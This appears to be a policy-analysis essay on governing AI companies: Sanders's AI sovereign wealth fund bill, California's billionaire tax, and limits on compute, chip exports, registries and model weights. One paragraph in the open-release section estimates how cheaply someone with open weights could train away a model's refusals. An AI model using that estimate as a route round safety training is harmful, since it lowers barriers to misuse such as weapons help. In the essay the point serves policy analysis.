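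Israel's history also suggests that when a legislature bans one way of keeping control, owners switch to another. From 1990, companies newly listing in Tel Aviv could issue only one class of shares, which left pyramids as the main way to keep control with a small investment. At American AI companies, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk get their extra votes from special classes of shares instead, so a limit on pyramid layers would not affect them. A ban on ten-vote shares might, but Congress would have to limit pyramids in the same law to keep owners from switching to them. The SEC's old duty to remove unfair distributions of voting power covered both share classes and pyramids.

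### From a law article to a Senate bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would transfer shareholder votes to the state rather than limit how owners collect them. The idea comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, a law article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz that proposes a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in stock. They want the tax to compensate people whose work the companies used for training, support workers who lose their jobs, give the public a say on discrimination by AI systems, and counter the concentration of wealth.

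Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe several kinds of stock the state could demand. A company could issue the same mix of shares it already has. It could instead put its AI business into a separate entity and give the state part of that. The public would then not own part of unrelated businesses, but the stake's value would be easier to understate because the entity would have no outside shareholders monitoring it. Or Congress could design a new type of share with fixed rights to votes, board seats or profits.

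Sanders chose the same mix of shares and added a separation rule so that the public would own part of only the AI business. His bill departs from the article on the size of the stake, taking half of each company at once. Bearer-Friend and Polcz do not name a rate but write that they "do not envision a controlling interest", and they want a one-time tax because even a low annual tax would eventually add up to control.

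### Which companies would have to pay

The tax applies to corporations and partnerships with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI businesses. The bill counts AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics as AI businesses. Companies under common control count as one, so a laboratory could not avoid the tax by splitting itself into smaller companies.

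A second test applies only to AI services. A company provides these if it develops, distributes or sells a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so a cloud company that sells access to someone else's large model would also be covered. The Treasury would adjust the threshold each year as training methods became more efficient.

A chipmaker with no models of its own would also have to pay the tax, because "AI computing infrastructure" includes chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres. The robotics category covers machines that use AI to work partly without human control, so it might include makers of tractors or warehouse equipment. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, predicts that the tax would reach well beyond the leading AI firms.

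Under the receipts test, a laboratory that kept its models for its own research could become very powerful before it owed the tax, although most of today's leading laboratories sell far more than $200 million of AI a year.

The bill would also require a business that bought more than roughly $30 million of AI equipment or services in a year to report the amount and the seller to the tax authority. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested such reports to catch companies that deny being in the AI business. The reports would also improve the data on compute by showing regulators who sells to whom, though not what the buyers do with their chips.

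### Half of every class of shares

A company would pay by issuing new shares until the government held 50% of each class. A company with 100 shares, for example, would have to issue 100 more. It could not use existing shares or shares it had bought back, and this requirement would override any limit in its charter.

For example, a company might have 100 ordinary shares with one vote each, held by the public, and 20 shares with ten votes each, held by its founder. The founder has 200 of the 300 votes. After the tax, the fund has another 100 ordinary shares and 20 founder shares, which carry 300 votes, so the founder has 200 of 600.

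| Holder | Votes before | Votes after | Dividends before | Dividends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 67% | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| Public shareholders | 33% | 17% | 83% | 42% |
| Fund | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The founder's share of the votes falls from 67% to 33%, so she can no longer pass a motion alone. The fund can block any motion that needs more than half of all votes, but it would need one vote besides its own to pass it.

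The class of the new shares affects control as much as their number does. If the company gave the fund 120 ordinary shares, the founder would keep 48% of the votes and the fund would have 29%. If the new shares carried no votes, the founder would keep her 67%. The fund would get half the dividends in all these cases, so a report on its income would not show whether anyone had lost control.

The bill halves every existing holder's votes. If Meta and SpaceX spun off their AI businesses with their present share classes, Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes at Meta would become about 30% in its AI business. Musk's 85% at SpaceX, based on its May 2026 filing, would become about 43% in its AI business.

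The rule would also affect Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, perhaps unintentionally. On a literal reading, Anthropic would have to give the fund as many Class T shares as the trustees hold. The trustees might then be unable to elect directors without the fund's agreement.

A company that underpaid the tax would be taxed at 60% instead of 50%. This penalty would give the fund a majority, so a dispute over the number of shares could end with the state controlling the company.

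### The cost of raising money afterwards

After the initial payment of the tax, a company would have to give the fund one share for every new share it issued, including shares for employees. This would stop founders from diluting the fund's stake, and the fund would receive one share for each of Meta's new nonvoting shares. It would also make selling new shares very expensive for a company.

Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the tax, with half owned by the fund and half by private investors, and it sells new shares to raise $50 billion for chips. If the chips are worth what they cost, the company will then be worth $250 billion, and the fund's half will rise from $100 billion to $125 billion. The new investors need shares worth the $50 billion they paid, which leaves the earlier private owners with $75 billion, down from $100 billion. The $25 billion they lose to the fund is half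 of what the company raised.

Companies would therefore prefer to borrow or spend their profits. Alphabet and Microsoft can do that easily, but a laboratory that still makes losses may have to sell shares. The clause could slow the overall growth of compute while helping the richest companies pull ahead. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment in AI, but consider that a smaller risk than the harms they want to address.

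### Board seats and directors' duties

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, which leaves open how independent they would be. The commission would have to put as many representatives on each company's board as the fund's shares allow.

This could give the fund more than half the board. Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, the candidates with the most votes ordinarily win, and shareholders who don't vote aren't counted. In the example, the fund has 300 votes and the other shareholders together have 300. If the holders of ten ordinary shares forget to vote, the fund wins every contested seat by 300 votes to 290. Public shareholders often don't vote, so a 50% stake would usually give the fund control of the board unless the company's charter divided the seats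 differently. Mergers and changes to the charter require a majority of all votes, including those not cast, so the fund could block them but not approve them alone.

The fund's representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors ordinarily owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. The bill would let the representatives pursue these five goals even when doing so hurt shareholders financially, and nobody could sue them for it. If they persuaded a board to delay a risky model at a cost of $20 billion, the delay would be lawful.

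The bill does not rank the goals, though they can conflict. For example, closing a data centre might reduce pollution but eliminate local jobs. American Action Forum fears that the other directors would also change their positions to avoid retaliation from the government. Sanders intends the representatives to have real influence. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* quotes him as wanting to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI.

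### One shareholder in every laboratory

The fund would hold half of OpenAI and half of its competitors. Economists call this common ownership, and it can weaken competition. Suppose one laboratory could earn an extra $2 billion by cutting its prices, while its rival would lose $3 billion. The first laboratory's private shareholders would gain $1 billion and favour the cut. The fund would gain $1 billion at one company but lose $1.5 billion at the other, so it would prefer that prices stay high.

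Studies of American airlines, where the same investment funds own parts of several competitors, have reached different conclusions about how much this harms competition. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that common ownership had raised fares by 3 to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reexamined the evidence and found no such effect. A fund that owned half of every company would have far more influence than any airline investor, so even a finding of no effect in airlines would not rule out an effect in AI.

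Index funds legally own shares in nearly all large listed companies, so American Action Forum overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal. Its objection based on section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bars competitors from sharing directors, is more serious. The commission could send different people to different boards, but the antitrust agencies have argued that two directors who represent the same investor can count as one person.

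The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, or in any way that has that effect. The think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same five goals. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, which would reveal identical votes at rival companies, but secret agreements between board members would be harder to detect.

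The ban might also prevent the most valuable use of the fund's votes. Suppose the commission wanted to stop laboratories from training models above a certain size until they had better safeguards. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind, so the commission would want the same limit at every laboratory. But voting for that limit at two competitors would coordinate how they compete. Congress could make an exception for safety limits, though companies might then use safety as a pretext for restricting competition.

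### Ninety days to separate

AI companies would have 90 days to separate from all other businesses. They could not run, lend to or own shares in any other kind of business, or share directors or officers with companies in other industries. Those companies could not own AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rule.

This differs from the structural separation that Ramzanali and others propose, which would put chips, cloud services and models in separate companies. Under Sanders's bill, all three count as AI businesses, so one company could own them all. Google would have to separate its AI from its advertising business but could keep its chips, data centres and Gemini models together.

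The separation rule would also apply to some arrangements that give outsiders influence over AI laboratories. Vas Narasimhan could not remain both chief executive of Novartis and a director of Anthropic. Directors who sit on the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation would probably have to leave one of the boards. Amazon would have to give up its stake in Anthropic if it stayed in retail. The bill does not define what it means for another company to "hold" an AI company, and even pension funds might have to sell their shares in AI companies if the word is read literally.

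An individual could still own shares in both parts of a divided company. After a separation, Zuckerberg could keep his voting majority at Meta's social networks and about 30% of the votes in its AI business, but he could not be a director of both.

The deadline is very short. AT&T took two years to separate from its local telephone companies after agreeing to do it, and Israel gave its business groups up to six years. The wider costs of separation would also depend on how companies divided products such as Google's search engine, which now relies heavily on AI. The bill gives the Federal Trade Commission no test for deciding where the AI business ends.

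### A $350 billion payment without selling shares

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, after costs. That is about $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 per American.

But the fund would hold shares rather than cash, and the bill provides that no payment from it "shall require the sale" of those shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Since private investors would own the other half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is close to the combined amount that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were likely to invest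 in 2026.

If the companies instead paid dividends of 0.5% of their value, a high rate for many technology companies, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per person. The commission could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on chips. People who want to slow AI down might welcome that, but it would also reduce the growth that is supposed to pay for larger dividends later.

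Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the fund's stake is so large that it could regularly sell shares without losing influence. This is hard to reconcile with the bill and the arithmetic. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year and received no new ones, the first sale would reduce its stake to less than half, and the other shareholders could then outvote it if they all agreed. After eight years it would own about a third, no more than the founder's share of the votes in the example.

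Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could also borrow against its shares, as founders do. If it borrowed $350 billion a year at 5% interest and repaid nothing, it would owe about $4.4 trillion after ten years. The fund could manage that debt if AI companies' shares kept rising quickly, but a fall in share prices would be disastrous.

The bill could therefore limit founders' votes from the day the fund received its shares, but the fund probably could not pay everyone $1,000 a year without selling those shares. Avi-Yonah mentions collecting more shares each year as another way to raise money, but this could eventually leave private shareholders with nothing. He also warns that the public would hold the government responsible for harm caused by AI, because the government would own half of each company and could have objected.

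### The constitutional objections

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. AI companies' shareholders would lose half their claims on profits and half their votes, so they would almost certainly sue. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the government would not take anyone's shares, because each shareholder would keep the same number, although each share would be worth less. They also cite *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

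They acknowledge that the hardest question is whether shares are fungible, meaning that any share is as good as another, as with money. Some judges have treated a demand for money as a tax and a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset as a taking. Traded shares are close to cash, but no court has decided whether they are close enough for a demand for them to count as a tax.

The argument is weakest for founders' ten-vote shares, which matter most to control. These shares don't trade on an exchange, and they often convert to ordinary shares when sold. A court might accept a tax paid in ordinary shares but reject one paid in founders' shares. In the example, the fund would then have 29% of the votes instead of 50%.

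The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. That would be unworkable for a tax on AI companies because many of the largest are in California, which has about 12% of the population and so could owe only about 12% of the tax. The bill avoids this by calling the tax an excise on AI activity. In 1911, the Supreme Court accepted a federal tax on corporations' income as an excise on doing business in corporate form, which helps Sanders. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that their tax would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect.

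One legal test distinguishes a tax from a taking by how many people it affects, whether it targets particular property and whether it pays for general public needs. The bill looks like a taking on the first two criteria, because it would affect relatively few companies and demand a particular asset from each, but like a tax on the third, because its proceeds would go to health care, housing and payments to everyone. A tax payable in either cash or stock would be legally safer, but a rich company would choose cash and its founder would keep her votes.

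No court is likely to rule on this soon. Roll Call reported in June that the bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a tax on founders rather than their companies. It would have charged residents with at least $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth, with a lower rate for those just above the threshold. Supporters expected it to raise about $100 billion, mostly for health care.

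Technology founders worried that the state would value their companies by votes instead of shares. According to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, traded assets would count at market price. For other business interests, the state would presume that a person's ownership share was at least as large as her share of the votes. She could use a professional appraisal instead, but only with "clear and convincing" evidence that the presumption was substantially wrong.

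Proposition 40 used voting power as the starting point for estimating how much of a private company someone owned. The founder in the earlier example owns 17% of the shares and has 67% of the votes, so the state would have presumed that she owned 67% of the company. A successful appraisal could have lowered that figure.

The text was less clear about founders' shares in listed companies. Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, points out that these shares are not listed on an exchange, even though the company's ordinary shares are. He concludes that the presumption could apply to them, though he accepts that the drafters did not intend this. Four professors, including the economist Emmanuel Saez, replied that this interpretation was a misreading of the measure, according to TaxProf Blog's *Galle et al.: Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares* (2026).

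The professors' reading is plausible, because the tax board could also treat an asset as publicly traded if its value was easy to determine by similar means. Founders' shares usually convert into ordinary ones with a known price. But Walczak is right that the wording left the decision to the board. He adds that challenging the board's valuation would have been risky, since penalties for undervaluing assets could reach 40% of the unpaid tax.

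The dispute mattered much more for founders' tax bills than for their control. Suppose the founder in the example has no other assets, and her 20 shares turn into ordinary shares when she sells them. If the state valued her shares at market price, the 5% tax would equal the value of one share, and selling it would leave her with 190 of 291 votes, or 65%. If the state instead treated her as owning 67% of the company, or 80 of its 120 shares, she would owe the value of four shares, and selling them would leave her with 160 of 264 votes, or 61%. She would have to sell somewhat more to cover income tax on the sales but would still keep her majority, whereas Sanders's bill would cut her to 33% of the votes.

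Founders of private companies might not have had to sell anything at first. A person whose tax exceeded the value of all her traded assets could have deferred part of it until she took money out of her company or sold her stake. This would have protected young companies from forced sales and also let their founders keep all their votes.

California voters rejected a wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Opponents spent $378 million, which was more than ten times what supporters spent but less than 0.4% of the tax that supporters hoped to collect. The campaign was therefore a good investment for anyone who thought it might change the result. Google co-founder Sergey Brin was among the large donors. Opposition from Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's main teachers' union also contributed to the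 defeat.

Voters narrowly approved a competing measure, Proposition 42, that bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that only another ballot measure can undo the ban. The health-care union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028. In the same election, Californians extended a higher tax rate on large incomes, and voters in Washington state upheld a tax on household income above $1 million. Founders who keep their shares and take little income will pay little under either tax.

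## Technical studies of limits on compute and model weights

An AI company needs chips to train and run its models, whoever holds its shareholder votes, so a government can restrain the company's owners by limiting its compute. It can also end their exclusive control of a model by giving others access to the weights. Both approaches depend on practical matters, such as whether officials can find and count chips and tell what they are used for.

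### Why chips are easier to control than files

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models:

- Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs industrial cooling, a large building and permits.
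- It is excludable. Whoever has a chip can disconnect other users, and two people can't use the same capacity at the same time.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one is.
- Few suppliers make it. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

A finished model is much harder to control because anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost, and the original holder may never notice. Sastry and colleagues compare this problem with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method.

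The supply of chips is still concentrated, but some of the other advantages have weakened since 2024. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives several reasons. Smugglers move chips without leaving records. Developers are learning to train one model across several distant clusters, each of which might be too small to attract attention. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by somewhere between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem (inference scaling).

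*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes two methods that reduce the compute a developer needs. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's answers and needs much less compute to reach similar ability. In fine-tuning, a developer gives an existing model extra training, typically with less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Officials can still count chips, but they learn less from the count about what a developer can build.

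### Thresholds, caps and total holdings

Most proposed limits on compute count the operations used to train one model. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token it learns from, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses:

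6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just under 10²⁵, and the same model would pass that figure if trained on 24 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out the operations used in failed runs and most of those used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems many times. A law has to specify whether these operations count.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in a law later that year.

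Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments base rules on compute rather than on dangerous abilities because they often discover those abilities only after training, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations beforehand. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), training thresholds are a useful first filter, but inference scaling means they are not a sufficient system of regulation.

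A compute cap prohibits AI systems that exceed a set amount of computation, while a threshold only subjects them to regulation. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations for any one model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an international ban on training runs above a set size. Under this ban, governments would move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade.

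Such a cap would have to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability shrank 3-fold a year, a cap of 10²⁷ operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10²⁵ after three years to keep out the same models. If it shrank 60-fold a year, the cap would have to drop to about 5 × 10²¹, which a single H100 could perform in less than five months. Regulators could enforce the higher of these two caps by watching large data centres, but not the lower one. The uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore matters more than the exact starting figure.

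A cap on each training run also does not limit how much compute a company holds. In training, an H100 might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 40% of its maximum. A company with a million H100s could then perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations a year, enough to train a dozen models at Aguirre's limit. Google, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, could train more than 60 a year. Aguirre's speed limit would restrict each AI system to roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed, but a company with a million could run ten systems at that limit.

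To limit total holdings, a government would need to cap either how many chips each company holds or its share of the world's total. Belfield suggests a conditional cap on the number of chips, under which only developers that accept oversight could accumulate enough for the largest training runs. A company that complied could still hold any amount. Caps on a company's share of compute are rare even as proposals. The closest example is a US export rule of January 2025, which would have let large cloud companies put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one country outside a group of allies. The rule did not limit a company's share of the world's total.

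| Limit | Example | What a company with a million H100s could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Safety duties above 10²⁵ operations | Train a model of any size if it fulfils the duties |
| Cap on a training run | 10²⁷ operations | Train about a dozen such models a year |
| Cap on a company's stock | 500,000 H100s | Sell half its chips and rent them back, if rented chips don't count |
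| Share cap | 40% of all AI compute | Keep growing as fast as its competitors |

### The export caps of January 2025

The most detailed government plan to cap holdings of AI chips applied to countries. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the plan, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in the last week of Biden's presidency. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders. Most other countries would each have had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 through 2027. A government that promised to protect the chips could have doubled its cap.

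A chip's total processing performance is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. The cap therefore equaled about 50,000 H100s per country, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

Google owned about 100 times as much compute at the end of 2025, and the rule would not have limited how much it could hold in the United States. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though exports to the 18 allies could qualify for an exception. For exports to other countries, BIS would have refused licences by default. A laboratory that kept its weights in the United States would not have needed a licence, so the rule would have protected American companies' exclusive control of their models.

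*Export Controls on AI Chips*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, objects that export controls would lead customers to turn to Chinese chipmakers. Buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This is a reasonable long-term worry, but in the short term Chinese manufacturers had few AI chips to spare, since even companies in China had few.

ITIF's practical objections to capping a country's chip imports are harder to answer. If a country could import 25,000 chips and three American companies each applied to sell it 10,000, officials would have to choose between them. A seller also could not tell whether its order would exceed the cap without knowing how many chips its competitors had sold. ITIF would instead have officials control the largest clusters, those of 100,000 to 400,000 chips, and judge models by their performance. A limit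 on clusters would come closer to limiting companies' power, because only a few companies can build clusters that large.

The country caps never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, only in November 2026.

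### Registries, cloud reports and rented chips

Any cap on holdings needs a record of who has the chips. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity number and recording every change of owner in a registry. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If a company had secretly sold 1% of its registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. But a registry would not include chips smuggled before it began, and it would not record how chips were used.

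*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and cut off those that break the rules. A cloud company already knows who rents its chips and how heavily they use them. From this it could probably distinguish training from inference and estimate the number of operations. It would need to see a customer's code and data to check what the model was trained on or whether the customer had tested it for dangers.

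A customer could evade a reporting threshold by dividing its work. If it performed 6 × 10²⁵ operations with each of two cloud companies, neither would see a run above 10²⁶, although the total was 1.2 × 10²⁶. A regulator would have to add up the reports. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to compute that AI companies provide to themselves, including compute in Meta's and Google's own data centres. They expect little effect on competition because the duties would apply only to very large customers. But Google would be checking on Anthropic, a competitor, so a regulator would need to restrict what Google could do with the information.

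Rented chips complicate a cap because both the owner and the renter have power over them. OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips, would escape a cap on ownership, while a cap on use would let a cloud company own any number of chips. The safest solution is to count each chip toward both the owner's limit and the user's.

BIS (2026) introduced a rule in November to stop companies from avoiding American export controls by renting chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. That many H100s would take about a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations.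 Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting the chips between buildings.

The controls also cover affiliates. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in May, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. A cap on American companies could use the same test, but it would also have to count companies that share a founder rather than a parent.

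Chips could enforce some limits. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which would restrict the size of a cluster, and chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. Such features would make a cap much harder to evade, but an authority could use them to switch off a political opponent's system as well as a dangerous one.

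### What the cap-and-trade model proves

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, proposes tradable permits only for the inference that companies do for their customers. The permits are meant to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they fear that a cap would harm research.

In the model, a company performs x operations a year, each of which costs a. More computation reduces its model's errors, but each further operation helps less, at a rate that depends on a number k. The company chooses x to maximise:

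−x⁻ᵏ − ax

The best choice is (k / a)^(1/(k+1)). If allowances trade at a price b per operation, each operation effectively costs a + b, because the company has to buy an allowance or give up the chance to sell one. The best choice then falls to:

(k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

For example, if k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the company cuts its computation from 1 unit to 0.5. The number of free allowances it receives affects its profit but not how much computation it chooses to do.

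The proof treats a company's allowances as fixed, but in the proposed system they depend on how much computation the company does. The government would calculate them by multiplying each company's computation by a benchmark for the electricity an efficient company needs per unit. If the benchmark were 1 watt per unit and a company needed only 0.8, each further unit could eventually give it an extra 0.2 of an allowance to sell. An efficient company might then do more computation. The European carbon market, which Bornstein and Bedi use as a model, delays this effect by averaging output over two years but does not remove it.

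The system would also do little to limit control over AI. The companies that serve the most customers would receive the most allowances, and they could move chips from customers to their own research without needing allowances for it. A start-up with very efficient models could earn money by selling allowances, but not much if it had few customers.

### Whether a lead in compute lasts

Limits on compute would matter less if large amounts of it gave companies only a small advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this advantage will shrink. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. Both measure their models by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The relationship between loss and training operations, C, is:

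loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The table applies the following assumptions to two developers that both start with $1,000. No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7, because some of human language is unpredictable. Each year, better hardware lets both developers buy 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year.

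| Years after the start | Leader's spending on a model | Meek developer's spending | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's spending keeps growing. The leader has less and less left to learn, while the meek developer benefits from cheaper computing and better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues find that the result changes little if the leader's spending grows more slowly or stops growing.

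A small difference in loss can still mean a large difference in ability, especially on long tasks. After ten years, the meek model's loss is about 0.10 above the minimum and the leader's is about 0.014, which is seven times as close to the minimum. On a task of 100 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right would finish without error 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would do so 90% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues also find that a leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps.

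They name two other exceptions. A model that learns through reinforcement learning or from data it has generated can go beyond predicting human text, so the formula may not apply. In a contest such as hacking, a slight advantage may be enough to win every time. Both exceptions matter for control over AI, since companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and a company could use its lead against competitors. They also assume that both developers have the same algorithms. A laboratory that used its compute to discover better ones and kept them secret could stay ahead for longer.

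The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models on a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by size instead, the gap held steady or grew. The delay before open-weight models match closed ones has shown no consistent trend since 2024.

If the argument is right, compute caps would be less necessary for preventing a lasting monopoly on capable AI, and less able to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Gundlach and colleagues expect a "governance window" during which a few organisations are far ahead. Regulators could use that time to prepare safeguards, but the leaders could use it to gain power they would keep after others caught up.

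### Open release, licences and custody

Governments could also make developers share control of their weights. Open release would do this most completely. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes BigScience, a research collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer. He also warns of "openwashing", in which a company calls a model open but withholds much of what others need to use or study it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission.

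Open release is also the hardest choice to reverse. The weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, which can be copied in less than 15 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away. Even if this took 1% of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model, it would require about 44,000 hours on an H100 and cost less than $90,000 at $2 an hour. Terrorists who wanted help with a biological weapon could afford that. Releasing the weights of a model that can't provide such help carries little risk.

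A compulsory licence would give the weights only to companies that a regulator had approved, perhaps for a fee. Licensees could compete with the developer, and the regulator could require them to keep the weights secure. But each licensee would be another target for thieves. If each company had an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft among ten companies would be about 18%. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the level of security that would probably stop a criminal syndicate.

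In third-party custody, an independent body would hold the weights and run the model for its users, who would see only the answers. The custodian could refuse dangerous requests and serve the developer's competitors on equal terms. Garrido-Merchán describes data trusts, in which a trustee manages people's data in their interest, and a similar trust could hold weights. To keep the custodian from misusing the weights, the law could require that they be encrypted and the key divided among five bodies, at least three of which would have to agree before anyone could move the model.

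Custody works only if the developer has not kept a copy, and Barnett points out that nobody can reliably verify this. The custodian would therefore have to take charge before training began, for example by requiring the developer to train the model in the custodian's data centre. The custodian would also need enough chips to serve everyone, which would be expensive.

| Option | Who can run the model | Whether a government can reverse it | Who keeps the most power |
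|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone with enough chips | No | Companies with the most compute |
| Compulsory licence | The developer and approved companies | Only if every licensee deletes its copies | The developer, licensees and regulator |
| Third-party custody | The custodian, on behalf of users | Yes, if nobody has kept a copy | The custodian |

Barnett would prefer to prevent the training of models that could cause a catastrophe, because containing them afterwards is much harder. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. A government that shared the weights of such a model would therefore have to monitor far more places than one that prevented its training.

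### Whether safety limits protect the largest companies

The evidence on cost gives only limited support to critics' frequent argument that safety rules help established companies by making it expensive to compete. *AI Cap-and-Trade* discusses research in which European companies spent up to $35,000 a year complying with the AI Act, not counting certification and some other requirements. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on H100s rented at $2 an hour each costs about $14 million, so a developer that large could easily afford $35,000. The full cost of testing and securing a leading model is probably much higher, but is still likely to be a small part of what the developer spends.

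A fixed threshold would cover more small developers over time. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, the $14 million training run will cost less than $500,000 after ten years, and many universities and start-ups could reach the threshold. Belfield expects governments to raise it so that it covers only the leaders. But better algorithms also make models trained with 10²⁵ operations more capable each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold, so regulators can't use a single threshold to fully protect small developers and cover every dangerous model.

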